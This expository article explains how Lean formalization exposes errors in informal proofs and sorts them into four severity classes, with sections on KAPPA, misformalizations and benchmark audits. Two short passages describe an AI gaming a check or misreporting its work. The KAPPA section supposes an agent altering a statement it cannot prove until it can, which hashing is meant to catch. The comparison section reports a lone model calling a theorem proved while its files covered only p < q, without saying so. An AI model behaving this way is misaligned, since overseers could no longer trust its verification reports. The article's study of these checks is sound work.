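# Classifying the Errors That Formalization Finds in Informal Proofs

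## What formalization checks, and the four kinds of defect it finds

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical statement and its proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. Specialists have done it by hand for a few famous theorems, including the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. In 2026 AI systems became good enough to do much of the work themselves, which mathematicians call autoformalization. Formalizers often find something wrong with the original paper, ranging from a small step left to the reader to a false theorem. A count of errors doesn't distinguish between these. An example from November 2026 appears in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors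 in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable by Axiom's account.

### From prose to code

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, by a person or an AI, and skips whatever the writer expects the reader to supply. An informal proof of the inequality a² + b² ≥ 2ab can simply note that (a − b)² is never negative. A formal proof has to spell out the rest. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026), a paper on a toolkit of AI agents that checks the proofs in statistics papers, does this in three steps. It states the identity a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)², then shows that the right-hand side is at least zero, and concludes that the left-hand side is too. A small automatic procedure then derives the inequality.

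The second lemma in their demonstration is deliberately wrong. It claims that x² ≥ x for every real number x because x and x − 1 always have the same sign. A hurried reader might accept this, but a formalizer has to prove the "same sign" step, and no proof exists. The lemma fails at x = 1/2, where it would require 1/4 ≥ 1/2. Most defects come to light when someone tries to justify a step, fails, and then has to find out why.

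The language here is Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs written as code. Lean has more users than other proof assistants, such as Coq, Isabelle and Mizar, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (a lay history of Lean by one of its funders). Lean's kernel is a small program that checks each step of a finished proof against the rules of logic. Accidental errors in the rest of the system, including the procedures that search for proofs and any AI that writes the code, do little harm because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

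Almost all formal work in Lean also draws on Mathlib, its main library of checked mathematics, which human experts review. Mathlib contains about 107,000 definitions and 221,000 theorems, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. A formalizer who needs prime numbers or probability measures takes them from Mathlib, which saves labour and removes one chance of defining them wrongly.

### What a checked proof certifies

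Acceptance by the kernel means that the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of Lean's official manual, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof, which is all the kernel checks, from what its statement means.

A formal statement can easily fail to mean what the informal one means. This is called a misformalization, and it is a fault of the translation, not of the paper. On the Xena blog, where Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes about Lean, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. Lean accepts the definition, but its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This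 mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove the statement. It is worse when the formal statement is true and provable but weaker than the one in the paper.

A reader who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the informal one in a few minutes, but for some theorems the comparison takes far more work. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, required more than 10,000 lines of new code when Xena described it, because Mathlib lacked the definitions. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

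A file can also look finished when it isn't. Lean lets a writer put the word "sorry" where a proof should go, so that the rest of the file still compiles. A one-line command lists the axioms behind a theorem and exposes any such hole. For AI-generated code that nobody has reviewed, The Lean Language Reference describes a stricter procedure. A person writes the statement in a separate trusted file, and a tool called comparator rebuilds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves that statement. This procedure would not catch a human error in the trusted file. The kernel has also had bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July 2026 fix for one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. For classifying the defects in papers, though, a wrong statement is a much more common concern than a kernel bug.

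A checked proof does not settle whether the *printed* proof works. A formalizer who gets stuck on a step may find another way around it and still prove the theorem. The theorem is then certain, but the paper's argument may still be broken. If the formalizer keeps no record of the change, it is a silent repair, and any later count will miss the defect. She and Wang designed KAPPA with this in mind. Its agents must follow the paper's own route, and when a step fails, they report it and leave the repair to the authors.

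### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

All this concerned only specialists until AI systems began to write research mathematics in bulk. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. By comparison, She and Wang estimate that a specialist can need weeks to formalize a single statistics paper.

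OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code.

By Xena's figure, around 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. (Quanta Magazine has "about a third" of the results. OpenAI promised to add formalizations as it obtained them, so the two may have counted at different times.) Of 290 results with Lean code, Xena found about 38, roughly one in eight, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The corollary is a real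 result, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Still, a paper can come with Lean code without Lean having checked its main theorem, and it takes some reading to tell whether it has.

The remaining prose will soon be checked. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that the company had cut the time to 30 hours by November. If that pace holds, formalizers will soon find hundreds of defects in AI-written papers, and somebody will have to decide how serious each one is.

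### Four classes and the order of questions

The cause of a defect doesn't reliably indicate how serious it is. A sign error may be a misprint that every reader corrects without noticing, or it may invalidate three papers. Severity depends on how much of the mathematics still holds once the defect is found, and four classes cover most cases.

- A *routine gap* is a true step that the writer left unargued and that a competent reader in the field could fill without a new idea.
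- A *missing hypothesis or edge case* is a statement that fails as printed only because the writer left out a condition or forgot to exclude a boundary case.
- A *false intermediate claim* is a lemma or step that is false although the main result resting on it is true.
- A *false main claim* is a headline result that is false, and stays false under any reading the authors could have intended.

To place a defect, start from the result in whose statement or proof the formalizer got stuck, and suppose that the translation into Lean was faithful. Then ask, in this order:

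1. Is the printed statement true? If it is, go to question 3.
2. If it is false, does a condition that the authors plainly intended save it? If so, the defect is a missing hypothesis or edge case. If not, go to question 4.
3. Is every step of the proof true? If so, the only thing missing is argument, and the defect is a routine gap as long as a competent reader could supply it. If some step is false, go to question 4.
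4. Does the paper's main result survive? If it is true, the defect is a false intermediate claim. If it is false, the defect is a false main claim.

The order of the questions affects how defects are classified. Every proof of a false statement contains a bad step, so starting with the steps would put every forgotten hypothesis among the false steps. Asking about intended conditions before asking about the main result separates a main theorem that merely fails to exclude n = 1 from one that is wrong for every n.

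Sometimes a proof fails and nobody can repair it or refute the theorem. Such a result is an unresolved main claim. It needs its own label because nobody has shown that the theorem is false.

### A note on sample variance

She and Wang wrote several short papers with deliberate defects to test KAPPA, and recorded the correct verdicts before running it. One of these papers collects six elementary facts about n observations x₁, …, xₙ, where n is at least 2. Their mean is x̄, and their sample variance s² is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by n − 1.

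The first three facts have no defects. Two are identities, and the third rests on a known inequality, which the note cites. Citing a result does not count as a gap, but the Lean proof then depends on that result being correct.

The fourth is Samuelson's inequality, |xᵢ − x̄| ≤ (n − 1)s/√n, which limits how far one observation can lie from the mean. The note's proof divides by s without handling the case s = 0. The first question in classifying a defect is whether the statement holds, and this one does at s = 0, because all the observations are then equal and both sides are zero. Any reader can add the missing case in one line, so the omission is a routine gap. If the inequality had failed at s = 0, the same omission would have belonged in the second class, missing edge cases.

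The fifth fact is the lemma that s² ≤ (1/n)Σxᵢ², which is false. For the two observations 1 and −1, the mean is 0, so s² = (1 + 1)/1 = 2, while the right-hand side is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The lemma's proof divides by n where it should divide by n − 1.

The lemma reduces to the requirement that (Σxᵢ)² ≥ Σxᵢ², which holds whenever no observation is negative. Adding that condition would save the lemma, but nothing suggests that the writer intended it, and the very next result applies the lemma to observations anywhere between −1 and 1. So the answer to the second question, whether an intended condition could save the lemma, is no, and the defect's class depends on what happens to the result that the lemma is used to prove.

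That result is the sixth and last, a corollary: if every observation lies between −1 and 1, then s² ≤ 2. The note has no headline theorem, so this corollary is treated here as its main result. It is true because, with the correct denominator, s² is at most Σxᵢ²/(n − 1), which is at most n/(n − 1), and that never exceeds 2 when n is 2 or more. The printed proof instead uses the chain s² ≤ (1/n)Σxᵢ² ≤ 1 ≤ 2, whose first inequality is false in general. The lemma behind the proof is false but the main result still holds, so the lemma is classified as a false intermediate claim.

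The same false lemma can belong to a different class if its role changes, even if its wording doesn't. If a paper's only theorem is that the sample variance never exceeds the mean of the squares, the observations 1 and −1 refute it as before, and the Lean file with the refutation could be identical. But the inequality is no longer used to prove a true result, so the defect is a false main claim. If the inequality instead appears in a paper about waiting times, which are never negative, and the theorem doesn't repeat that condition, the intended condition is plain and the defect is a missing hypothesis. One false inequality with one counterexample can thus fall into three of the four classes, and the sorter has to read the paper to determine which, because the Lean code doesn't contain that information.

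This is also why labels from a checking tool need some translation before anyone tallies them. KAPPA sorts problems by what the authors have to change, which is sensible feedback for an author, but its labels do not record how each problem affects the main result.

| KAPPA's label | When KAPPA applies it | Class by severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fair implicit step (not an issue) | Any careful reader would fill the step in the same way | Routine gap |
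| Exposition gap | The conclusion is true but the proof misses a range or case | Routine gap, if the missing case is easy |
| Domain clarification | The wording is ambiguous and the truth depends on the reading | Missing hypothesis or edge case, if the intended reading is true |
| Assumption gap | A step needs a hypothesis that the paper does not state | Missing hypothesis if the statement fails without it; otherwise usually a false intermediate claim |
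| Argument gap | The reason given for a step fails, though the conclusion may hold | False intermediate claim if a step is false and the main result true; unresolved if nobody can tell |
| Error | The printed conclusion has a counterexample | Any class except routine gap |

The bottom row is the one to watch. A tally of KAPPA's "errors" would mix forgotten conditions with collapsed theorems.

KAPPA's run on the sample-variance note also shows that labels can vary between runs. She and Wang had expected the corollary to pass on condition that the lemma was repaired. KAPPA instead recorded a separate argument gap against the corollary, because the link s² ≤ 1 is false and no correction of the lemma makes the printed chain true. They checked this verdict by hand and found it correct, although an earlier trial run had returned the one they expected. The two verdicts are equally severe, since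 both find a false claim beneath a true corollary. They differ in whether the note contains one defect or two, so a count of defects is less stable than a judgement about a paper's worst defect.

### The detection-failure indicator

The classes help in judging whether human experts can still catch the mistakes in proofs that AI systems write. An expert-passed AI proof is an AI-written proof that qualified people read for correctness and accepted before anyone formalized it. The detection-failure indicator is the share of these proofs in which later formalization finds a defect of a class that counts. People disagree about which classes should count, and the indicator's value depends heavily on that choice.

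## Deciding whether the paper or the formalization is at fault

The questions used to classify a defect assume that the translation into Lean was faithful, so someone has to check that first. When a formal proof stops, the formalizer knows only that the next step failed. The paper may be wrong or incomplete, but the failure may also have a cause that isn't a defect in the paper: the Lean statement may differ from the printed one, Mathlib may lack something the step needs, or the prover, usually an AI system with a fixed budget, may have given up on a step that is true and provable.

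### Why formal proofs stop

When a formalization gets stuck, the paper is often not the main cause. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that formalizes long proofs, and reports a run on two Erdős problems. The agents worked from a blueprint, a plan that breaks a proof into small statements and links each to its Lean version. Wherever the work got stuck, one agent recorded whether the blueprint had drifted away from a sound proof or the paper's own argument was incomplete. It attributed 26 of the 32 cases to drift and 6 to the paper. A formalizer who blamed the paper every time would have reported 32 defects instead of 6. However, this was a single run and an AI did the sorting, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

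When a prover runs out of budget, it is easy to mistake the failure for a gap in the paper. She and Wang encountered such a failure with one of the short papers they wrote to test KAPPA. The prover stopped at a technical condition that the paper takes for granted, and KAPPA recorded the result as unfinished because the budget had run out. On a second pass, a stronger model proved the step. *BlueprintRepair* (2026), on repairing failed proof plans, uses separate labels for statements the kernel has refuted and statements the prover could not prove within its budget. Only a refutation is evidence of falsehood, and it applies to the Lean statement, not necessarily to the paper's claim.

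One theorem in the same test paper involves the Brownian bridge, a random process that KAPPA's version of Mathlib does not define. She and Wang expected the check to stop there, without faulting the paper. Instead, the agent that drafts statements described the process by its properties, and the proof succeeded using two cited results. A person still had to confirm that a process with those properties exists, because otherwise the theorem would be vacuously true.

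Sometimes the cause is an ordinary software problem. In a run of an earlier version of KAPPA, the reviewing agent found the statement of an easy lemma faithful but rejected it twice because the permission system had blocked the agent's command to compile the file.

### False alarms from Lean's conventions

In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, Lean and Mathlib supply a value by convention. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the real square root of −1. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The natural numbers begin at 0, while many papers start them at 1. These conventions are consistent and make proofs easier to write, but they can change the meaning of a formula copied from a paper.

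Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, from Xena, shows how a false alarm would arise. An AI system that failed to prove the statement might look for a counterexample, and it would quickly find a = b = c = 0 with n = 3. The kernel would accept the refutation, and the log would appear to show a serious error in a famous theorem. Checking the counterexample against the printed theorem shows where the fault lies. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, so the zeros are not a counterexample to it. The Lean statement needs the conditions a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0, and the paper needs no change.

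Some counterexamples to a formal statement also refute the informal statement it came from. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from ProverBench, a set of test problems for AI provers. The problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Setting u = y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The printed problem swaps x and u, so n = 1 gives x = 2 and u = 1, and therefore y = 5. The left-hand side of the original equation is then 4 + 25 − 1 = 28, but the right-hand side is 40. Anyone can check this without Lean, so the fault lies in the source.

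Subtraction causes the same kind of false alarm as Fermat's zeros. The identity (a − b) + b = a holds for all integers, but if the formalizer declares a and b to be natural numbers, then a = 2 and b = 3 give (2 − 3) + 3 = 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 2. Division causes it too, since (a/b) · b = a fails at b = 0, where the quotient would never appear in a paper. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, a system for diagnosing faulty translations, classify the subtraction case under "truncation errors". They point out that such code compiles normally and that no proof technique can fix a statement that is already wrong.

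The conventions are harder to spot inside a long argument. In the run on the Erdős problems, several Lean statements referred to the sum of a divergent series. Lean assigns such a sum the value 0, so the statements looked meaningful even though they lacked a convergence condition. The agents had to rewrite the definitions in a number system that includes infinity.

A convention can also hide a defect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem in CombiBench, another benchmark, about the smallest period of a sequence. The formalizer required that no smaller number be a period, but forgot that 0 counts as a period under the Lean definition. No positive number could then meet the requirement, and a prover can derive any conclusion from a condition that nothing satisfies. A false theorem formalized with this mistake would therefore have passed.

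### How often translations go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives the most detailed count. It describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of which are open conjectures. Contributors have found and fixed 291 misformalizations. The paper sorts them into three levels by how much of the fault lies with the formalizer and how much with the informal text, and divides these levels into six types.

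| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the code differently from the way its writer read it, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooks how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer uses the wrong quantifier, say, or drops a condition that the source states | 140 | 48% |
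| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 | 8% |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as later texts repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 | 5% |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error or plainly does not say what its author meant | 1 | 0.3% |

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291, or 87%. One semantic error concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition.

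The one mathematical error in 291 is weak evidence about how often papers are wrong, because the collection consists of statements, many from lists of open problems, and a bad step in a published proof would never appear in it. The figures are more useful for deciding where to look first when a Lean statement turns out to be false. The maintainers regularly run AI provers over the collection to attempt proofs and disproofs, and when they inspect the results they mostly find misformalizations.

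Errors that come from implicit conventions are the hardest to assign. In one of his open problems, the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some sum of a member of one and a member of the other must be composite. The Lean version at first covered every N from 1 upwards, but at N = 1 both sets are {1} and their only sum, 2, is prime. Green's question concerns large N, although his text leaves that implicit. The translator is at fault for dropping a condition that every reader in the field would supply, because that condition is part of what the printed statement means. If competent readers could disagree about the condition, the paper should have stated it, and the omission is a missing hypothesis.

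Unfaithful statements can pass careful review. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, yet an audit of 100 statements in one release found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of these differed slightly from the originals but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove, which can lead a reader to blame the original claim for an error in the formalization. The other three were weaker than intended, so a proof of the formal statement could be mistaken for a proof of the original claim.

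Benchmarks have similar faults. In their June 2026 audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over about 10,000 problems from 13 released versions of five benchmarks and obtained 4,833 findings. Most of these are warnings. For instance, a checker would report a division if it could not prove that the denominator was nonzero. Such divisions account for 1,518 findings, and subtraction of natural numbers for another 796. In 398 cases the checker certified mechanically that something was wrong, for example by producing a counterexample or showing that no object satisfied the hypotheses.

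Neither total is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of one benchmark, miniF2F, so a single fault can appear several times. Improper axioms in ProverBench alone account for 199 findings, equal to half the certified total. Many of the warnings are also harmless, because the missing condition may be somewhere the checker does not cover.

The audit also included a small experiment to separate failures caused by bad statements from failures caused by weak provers. The authors gave 20 problems with certified faults to two AI provers, which solved none. After the authors corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other two. The first failures were no evidence of the provers' ability, since the statements were unprovable. Most of the problems remained unsolved after the correction, so fixing a faulty statement can still leave another cause of failure.

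### How KAPPA assigns blame

Proving a formal statement gives some evidence that the statement is correct. Buzzard remarks on Xena that the best evidence for Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is that Axiom's system proved it. A formalizer who is stuck lacks this evidence and needs to check the statement another way, preferably before spending effort on the proof. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes a tool for people and AI agents to work together, lists three faulty statements in a formalization about the Kakeya problem, a question in geometry. People found all three only after the fact. One had a hypothesis that nothing could satisfy, one was stronger than the text it was meant to translate, and one was false as stated.

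KAPPA therefore puts the review first. For each numbered result, one agent drafts the Lean statement and lists the steps of the paper's proof as separate claims, leaving the proofs blank. A second agent, running on a stronger model, compares the draft's hypotheses, domains, constants and quantifier order with the paper's, and checks that each step corresponds to a sentence in the printed proof. Quantifier order is easy to get wrong. If a paper claims that one constant C works for every n, a draft that lets C depend on n may be trivial to prove. A draft that fails the review goes back to the first agent.

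Once a draft passes, the reviewer records a hash of every definition and statement in it. A hash is a short string computed from the content, and almost any change to the content changes the string. Without this precaution, an agent that couldn't prove a statement might alter the statement until it could, and nobody would notice.

The prover then follows the paper's own argument. If the paper gives no valid reason for a step, the prover leaves a gap and carries on, so one bad step doesn't stop it from checking the others. Results the paper cites become named hypotheses in the Lean theorem. A final auditor recompiles everything, compares the fingerprints and confirms that no blanks or unexpected axioms remain.

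KAPPA sends a suspected defect through a separate procedure, in which an issue checker rules on it and tries to build a counterexample in Lean. Another agent reviews the ruling before KAPPA records it. For the false lemma x² ≥ x, the reviewing agent had to confirm that the refuted Lean statement matched the printed claim rather than a stronger one, and that x = 1/2 met every condition in the paper. Some defects don't allow a counterexample because the conclusion is true and only the reason given for it is bad. In those cases, the recorded evidence may have to be a reviewed argument.

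KAPPA's labels distinguish faults in the paper from faults in the formalization. The five kinds of issue in the earlier table, from "exposition gap" to "error", are all faults in the paper. Two further labels mark faults in the formalization. "Encoding error" means that the Lean draft does not match the paper, and "translation blocked" means that the library lacks something the translation needs. A result can also end as unfinished, which is not treated as a fault in either.

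The review mattered in a run on a published paper about heavy-tailed distributions, one of three papers with known errors that She and Wang used as tests. The reviewer rejected the first draft of one proposition. The draft's quantile function didn't match the one the paper defines, and the draft also assumed something false, so a proof of the main theorem from it would have been worthless. In addition, one step failed only on the domain that the drafting agent had picked. The reviewer called this last problem "a formalization-side manufactured counterexample, not a paper error". After the redrafted statement passed review, KAPPA still found that the paper's own proposition was missing a condition. A faulty draft therefore does not show whether the paper is correct, and the paper still has to be checked once the draft is fixed.

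Ambiguous wording calls for similar care. A lemma in another test paper states that p(1 − p)/n is positive for every p in "the unit interval", without specifying whether the interval includes its endpoints. At p = 0 the expression is zero, so a formalizer who includes the endpoints can refute the lemma. The drafting agent excluded them because the paper's proof states that p and 1 − p are both positive. The reviewer agreed, on the principle that "representation choices must not manufacture a paper error". KAPPA proved the lemma without the endpoints, refuted it with them, and asked the authors which they meant.

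She and Wang compared this procedure with the same language model working alone with Lean. On 23 results from the three published papers, the model alone classified 20 correctly and KAPPA all 23. The evidence differed more than the accuracy. Six of the model's verdicts relied on an assumption it had not mentioned, relied on a statement narrower than the paper's, or had no Lean file to support them. None of KAPPA's verdicts had these problems. In one case the model reported a theorem as proved when its files covered only p < q. Its summary did not mention this restriction, which could be found only by reading every file. These numbers are small, and KAPPA's reviewers are also language models. She and Wang acknowledge that 42 results in seven papers, each checked once, are too few to estimate error rates.

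### When ambiguous failures count as code errors

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame for a different purpose, to decide what to redo. It solves competition problems in prose and then proves the answers in Lean. When a proof attempt fails, an AI judge labels the failure a mathematical error or a code error. A mathematical error sends the problem back to the model that solved it, and a code error sends the Lean proof back for repair. The judge is instructed, "When evidence is ambiguous, return code_error," and to label a difficult or unsolved proof a code error as well.

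This rule is sensible for a system that can try again. MAGENTA allows up to 4,096 proof attempts per statement, so a wrong label usually wastes only some computing time. But the log will undercount mathematical errors. If bad mathematics causes 50 failures and the evidence is clear in 30 of them, a judge that follows its instructions perfectly records the other 20 as code errors. Those 20 are probably the subtle errors that a human reader was most likely to miss. A blatantly false claim tends to have a simple counterexample, while a subtle gap may only make the prover run out of time.

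The judge can also wrongly label a failure mathematical. Leang and colleagues traced the causes of 14 failures that it had labelled mathematical, all from their smallest model's work on one competition. Two received the label after repeated attempts to repair the Lean proof failed, which is weak evidence of a mathematical mistake. Making "mathematical error" the default would produce many more labels with such weak support. A count of defects needs a third label, like KAPPA's "unfinished", for failures that nobody has explained.

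In MAGENTA, one judge checks whether the Lean statement matches the problem and the proposed answer, and it is instructed to accept a faithful statement of a wrong answer. Reviewers of translations should follow the same rule. A faithful translation of a false theorem is a false Lean statement, and a reviewer who quietly corrects it removes the defect that the check was supposed to find.

The judge's comparison with the original problem matters a good deal. On the 30 problems of one competition, a version of MAGENTA without the judge produced 11 checked proofs, 5 of which certified a wrong answer. With the judge, MAGENTA produced 19 checked proofs and no wrong answers.

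### A missing overbar

A translation can go wrong before anyone writes any Lean. On August 1, 2026, two months before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced proofs of ten results. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these proofs. One concerned the sixth chapter, on quantum parallel repetition, where players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. An early audit of that chapter reported that a lemma had a condition the wrong way round.

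The condition in the manuscript is that an average of the probabilities P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) is greater than a threshold δ. Wᵢ stands for success in the i-th copy, W_D for success in a set of copies already chosen, and the bar over W for "not", so the formula concerns the probability of failure. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the extracted formula gave the probability of success instead. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that it could even have supported a counterexample. The revised audit withdrew the objection after the typeset manuscript was inspected, and found no confirmed mathematical defect in the argument.

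This case involved no formalization, but formalizing would not have helped. A formalizer could have translated the altered formula faithfully and refuted it with a proof that the kernel accepted. An independent reviewer working from the same extracted text would have agreed. KAPPA avoids this risk by working from a paper's LaTeX source.

AI systems also misread problems when no PDF is involved. Of the 14 failures that Leang and colleagues traced, four came from misinterpreting or miscopying the problem. In one, the model changed 17017 to 107017, and in another it applied a function seven times instead of six. Its later reasoning may have been sound for the altered problem.

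### Evidence to demand before charging a paper

Before anyone records a defect against a paper, the file should contain the following:

1. *The printed text.* It should include the exact claim or step, with the definitions and conditions that apply to it. Someone should have checked the wording against the typeset page or the LaTeX source, and noted the version of the paper.
2. *A reviewed Lean statement.* Someone other than its writer should have compared it with the printed text, and a fingerprint or similar record should show that it has not changed since.
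3. *A reason to think that the mathematics fails.* For a false claim, this should be a counterexample that the kernel accepts and that also works in ordinary notation, without help from an unwanted zero, truncated subtraction or division by zero. For a bad step, it can be a refutation of that step or a written explanation of why the paper's reason does not support it. An exhausted prover or a missing library theorem is not enough.
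4. *An independent confirmation.* A second reviewer should start from the original paper and check that the alleged defect concerns what the paper says, under any reading that its conventions allow.

If any of these is missing, the entry should stay undecided until someone supplies it. Sienicki and Sienicki use the label "verification incomplete" when the checking was not thorough enough to support a judgement either way. They keep it separate from an unresolved proof gap, where a reviewer has identified a necessary step that the paper does not justify. Undecided entries should stay in the published tally, because dropping them would make the papers look more reliable than anyone has shown them to be.

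## Routine gaps that a competent reader can fill

The routine gap is the mildest class of defect shown to come from the paper itself. Informal proofs contain many such gaps, mostly because writers leave them on purpose. The label is easy to misuse because people rarely re-examine a defect once someone has called it routine.

### Why writers leave steps out

Euclid leaves out half of an argument in the sixth proposition of the *Elements*. He wants to show that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then the sides AB and AC are equal. If they weren't, one would be greater. He supposes that AB is greater and derives a contradiction, but he never mentions the case where AC is greater. Readers don't need him to, because swapping the names B and C turns one case into the other without changing the hypothesis or the conclusion, so the same argument works.

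Lean needs a proof of that symmetry. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize the first three books of the *Elements* with a separate Lean step for each of Euclid's sentences. The agents therefore had to state and prove the symmetry for this proposition. An earlier formalization had avoided this by proving both cases separately.

A long paper requires a lot of this work. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) formalized a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*. Their library has 126,367 lines of Lean, more than 1,200 per page of the proof. Some of those lines build general theory that Mathlib lacked, and others spell out details that the original proof leaves to its readers.

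Writers have to learn how much to leave out. For *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen interviewed a PhD student and a supervisor about a paper they had co-written. The student knew the subject well but had never written a research paper for mathematicians. The student and supervisor spent two years revising a very detailed first draft.

### Steps the author knew and steps nobody checked

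An author who omits a step may or may not have worked it out. The philosopher Don Fallis named the two cases in 2003, and Hamami explains Fallis's definitions in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. An author leaves an *enthymematic gap* by not writing down the whole sequence of statements they have in mind. They leave an *untraversed gap* if they never checked directly that each statement in the sequence follows from earlier ones by a basic inference. Fallis calls a gap *inferential* if the author has made a mistake and the sequence they have in mind isn't a proof.

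According to Fallis, some untraversed gaps are universal, meaning that no mathematician has ever bridged them, and mathematicians sometimes accept the proofs anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* notes that later work by Line Edslev Andersen supports this. Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians about their refereeing make it plausible. As quoted in D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (2023), Andersen concludes that the mathematicians usually ask whether each intermediate result seems reasonable and whether tools of that type could prove it, and check line by line only the parts that look surprising or suspicious. Author and referee can therefore both accept an ordinary-looking step that no one has worked out.

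Fallis's distinction is hard for anyone but the author to apply, because it depends on what the author did before writing. With an AI-written manuscript, there may be nobody to ask. A test for sorting defects therefore has to rely on the text and on what readers can do with it.

### A test for routine gaps

Hamami shows why a gap can't be defined in terms of formal proof alone. If every step without a written-out formal derivation is a gap, almost all published proofs contain many. If a step is a gap only when no formal derivation of it *can* be given, a proof of the prime number theorem could state the axioms and then the theorem without any gap, because formalizers have derived that theorem in Isabelle. A compromise is to count steps that nobody can *routinely* formalize, but Hamami finds this too indefinite to use, since formalizing an ordinary proof is almost never routine.

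According to D'Alessandro, a knowledgeable reader of a proof with benign gaps can see which pieces are missing and needs little creativity to supply them. Filling the gaps may still take considerable effort, so a page of tedious algebra can be a routine gap.

A gap is routine if it meets four conditions:

1. The step is true.
2. It follows from what is already on the page or from standard facts.
3. The intended readers would fill it in much the same way.
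4. Filling it changes no later statement.

Euclid's missing case meets all four conditions. The condition about intended readers also matters for his practice of reading some facts off diagrams, which mathematicians accepted as rigorous for about two thousand years and now regard as a gap. Someone classifying errors by today's standards would find far more defects in the *Elements* than its original readers would have recognized.

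A gap isn't routine if two competent readers have different ideas of what is missing, so it is worth checking whether they agree. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which draws on 95 interviews with journal editors, found that people involved in peer review can disagree about whether a proof has substantial gaps.

A gap can fail the condition about later statements even when its correction looks harmless. In the proof that Lu and colleagues formalized, one step omits an error term of 2ζ₁. When ζ₁ is at most 1, this term is at most 2ζ₁^(1/8), so any reader can absorb it into the rest of the bound. But doing so changes the paper's bound from 200ζ₁^(1/4) + 40ζ₁^(1/8) to 200ζ₁^(1/4) + 42ζ₁^(1/8). Someone then has to correct the printed bound and check every later result that uses it, so the omission wasn't a routine gap, even though the final theorem had enough slack for the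 change.

A grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Under it, graders ignore routine algebra that a competent reader can fill in mechanically, but flag a gap as critical if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader can't fill it by standard methods. The policy also lists a missing case as an example of an error. That is reasonable for grading a solution, but in classifying defects in papers, an easy missing case can be routine, as the case s = 0 was in the note on sample variance.

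The "fair implicit step" that She and Wang use in KAPPA matches the third condition, but one of their test papers is an awkward case for it. A result in that paper relies on √(p(1 − p)/n) being concave in p, meaning its graph never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points. The paper calls this well known and doesn't prove it. The proof is short. If y = √(p(1 − p)), then (p − ½)² + y² = ¼, so the graph of y is the upper half of a circle, and dividing by √n only rescales it vertically.

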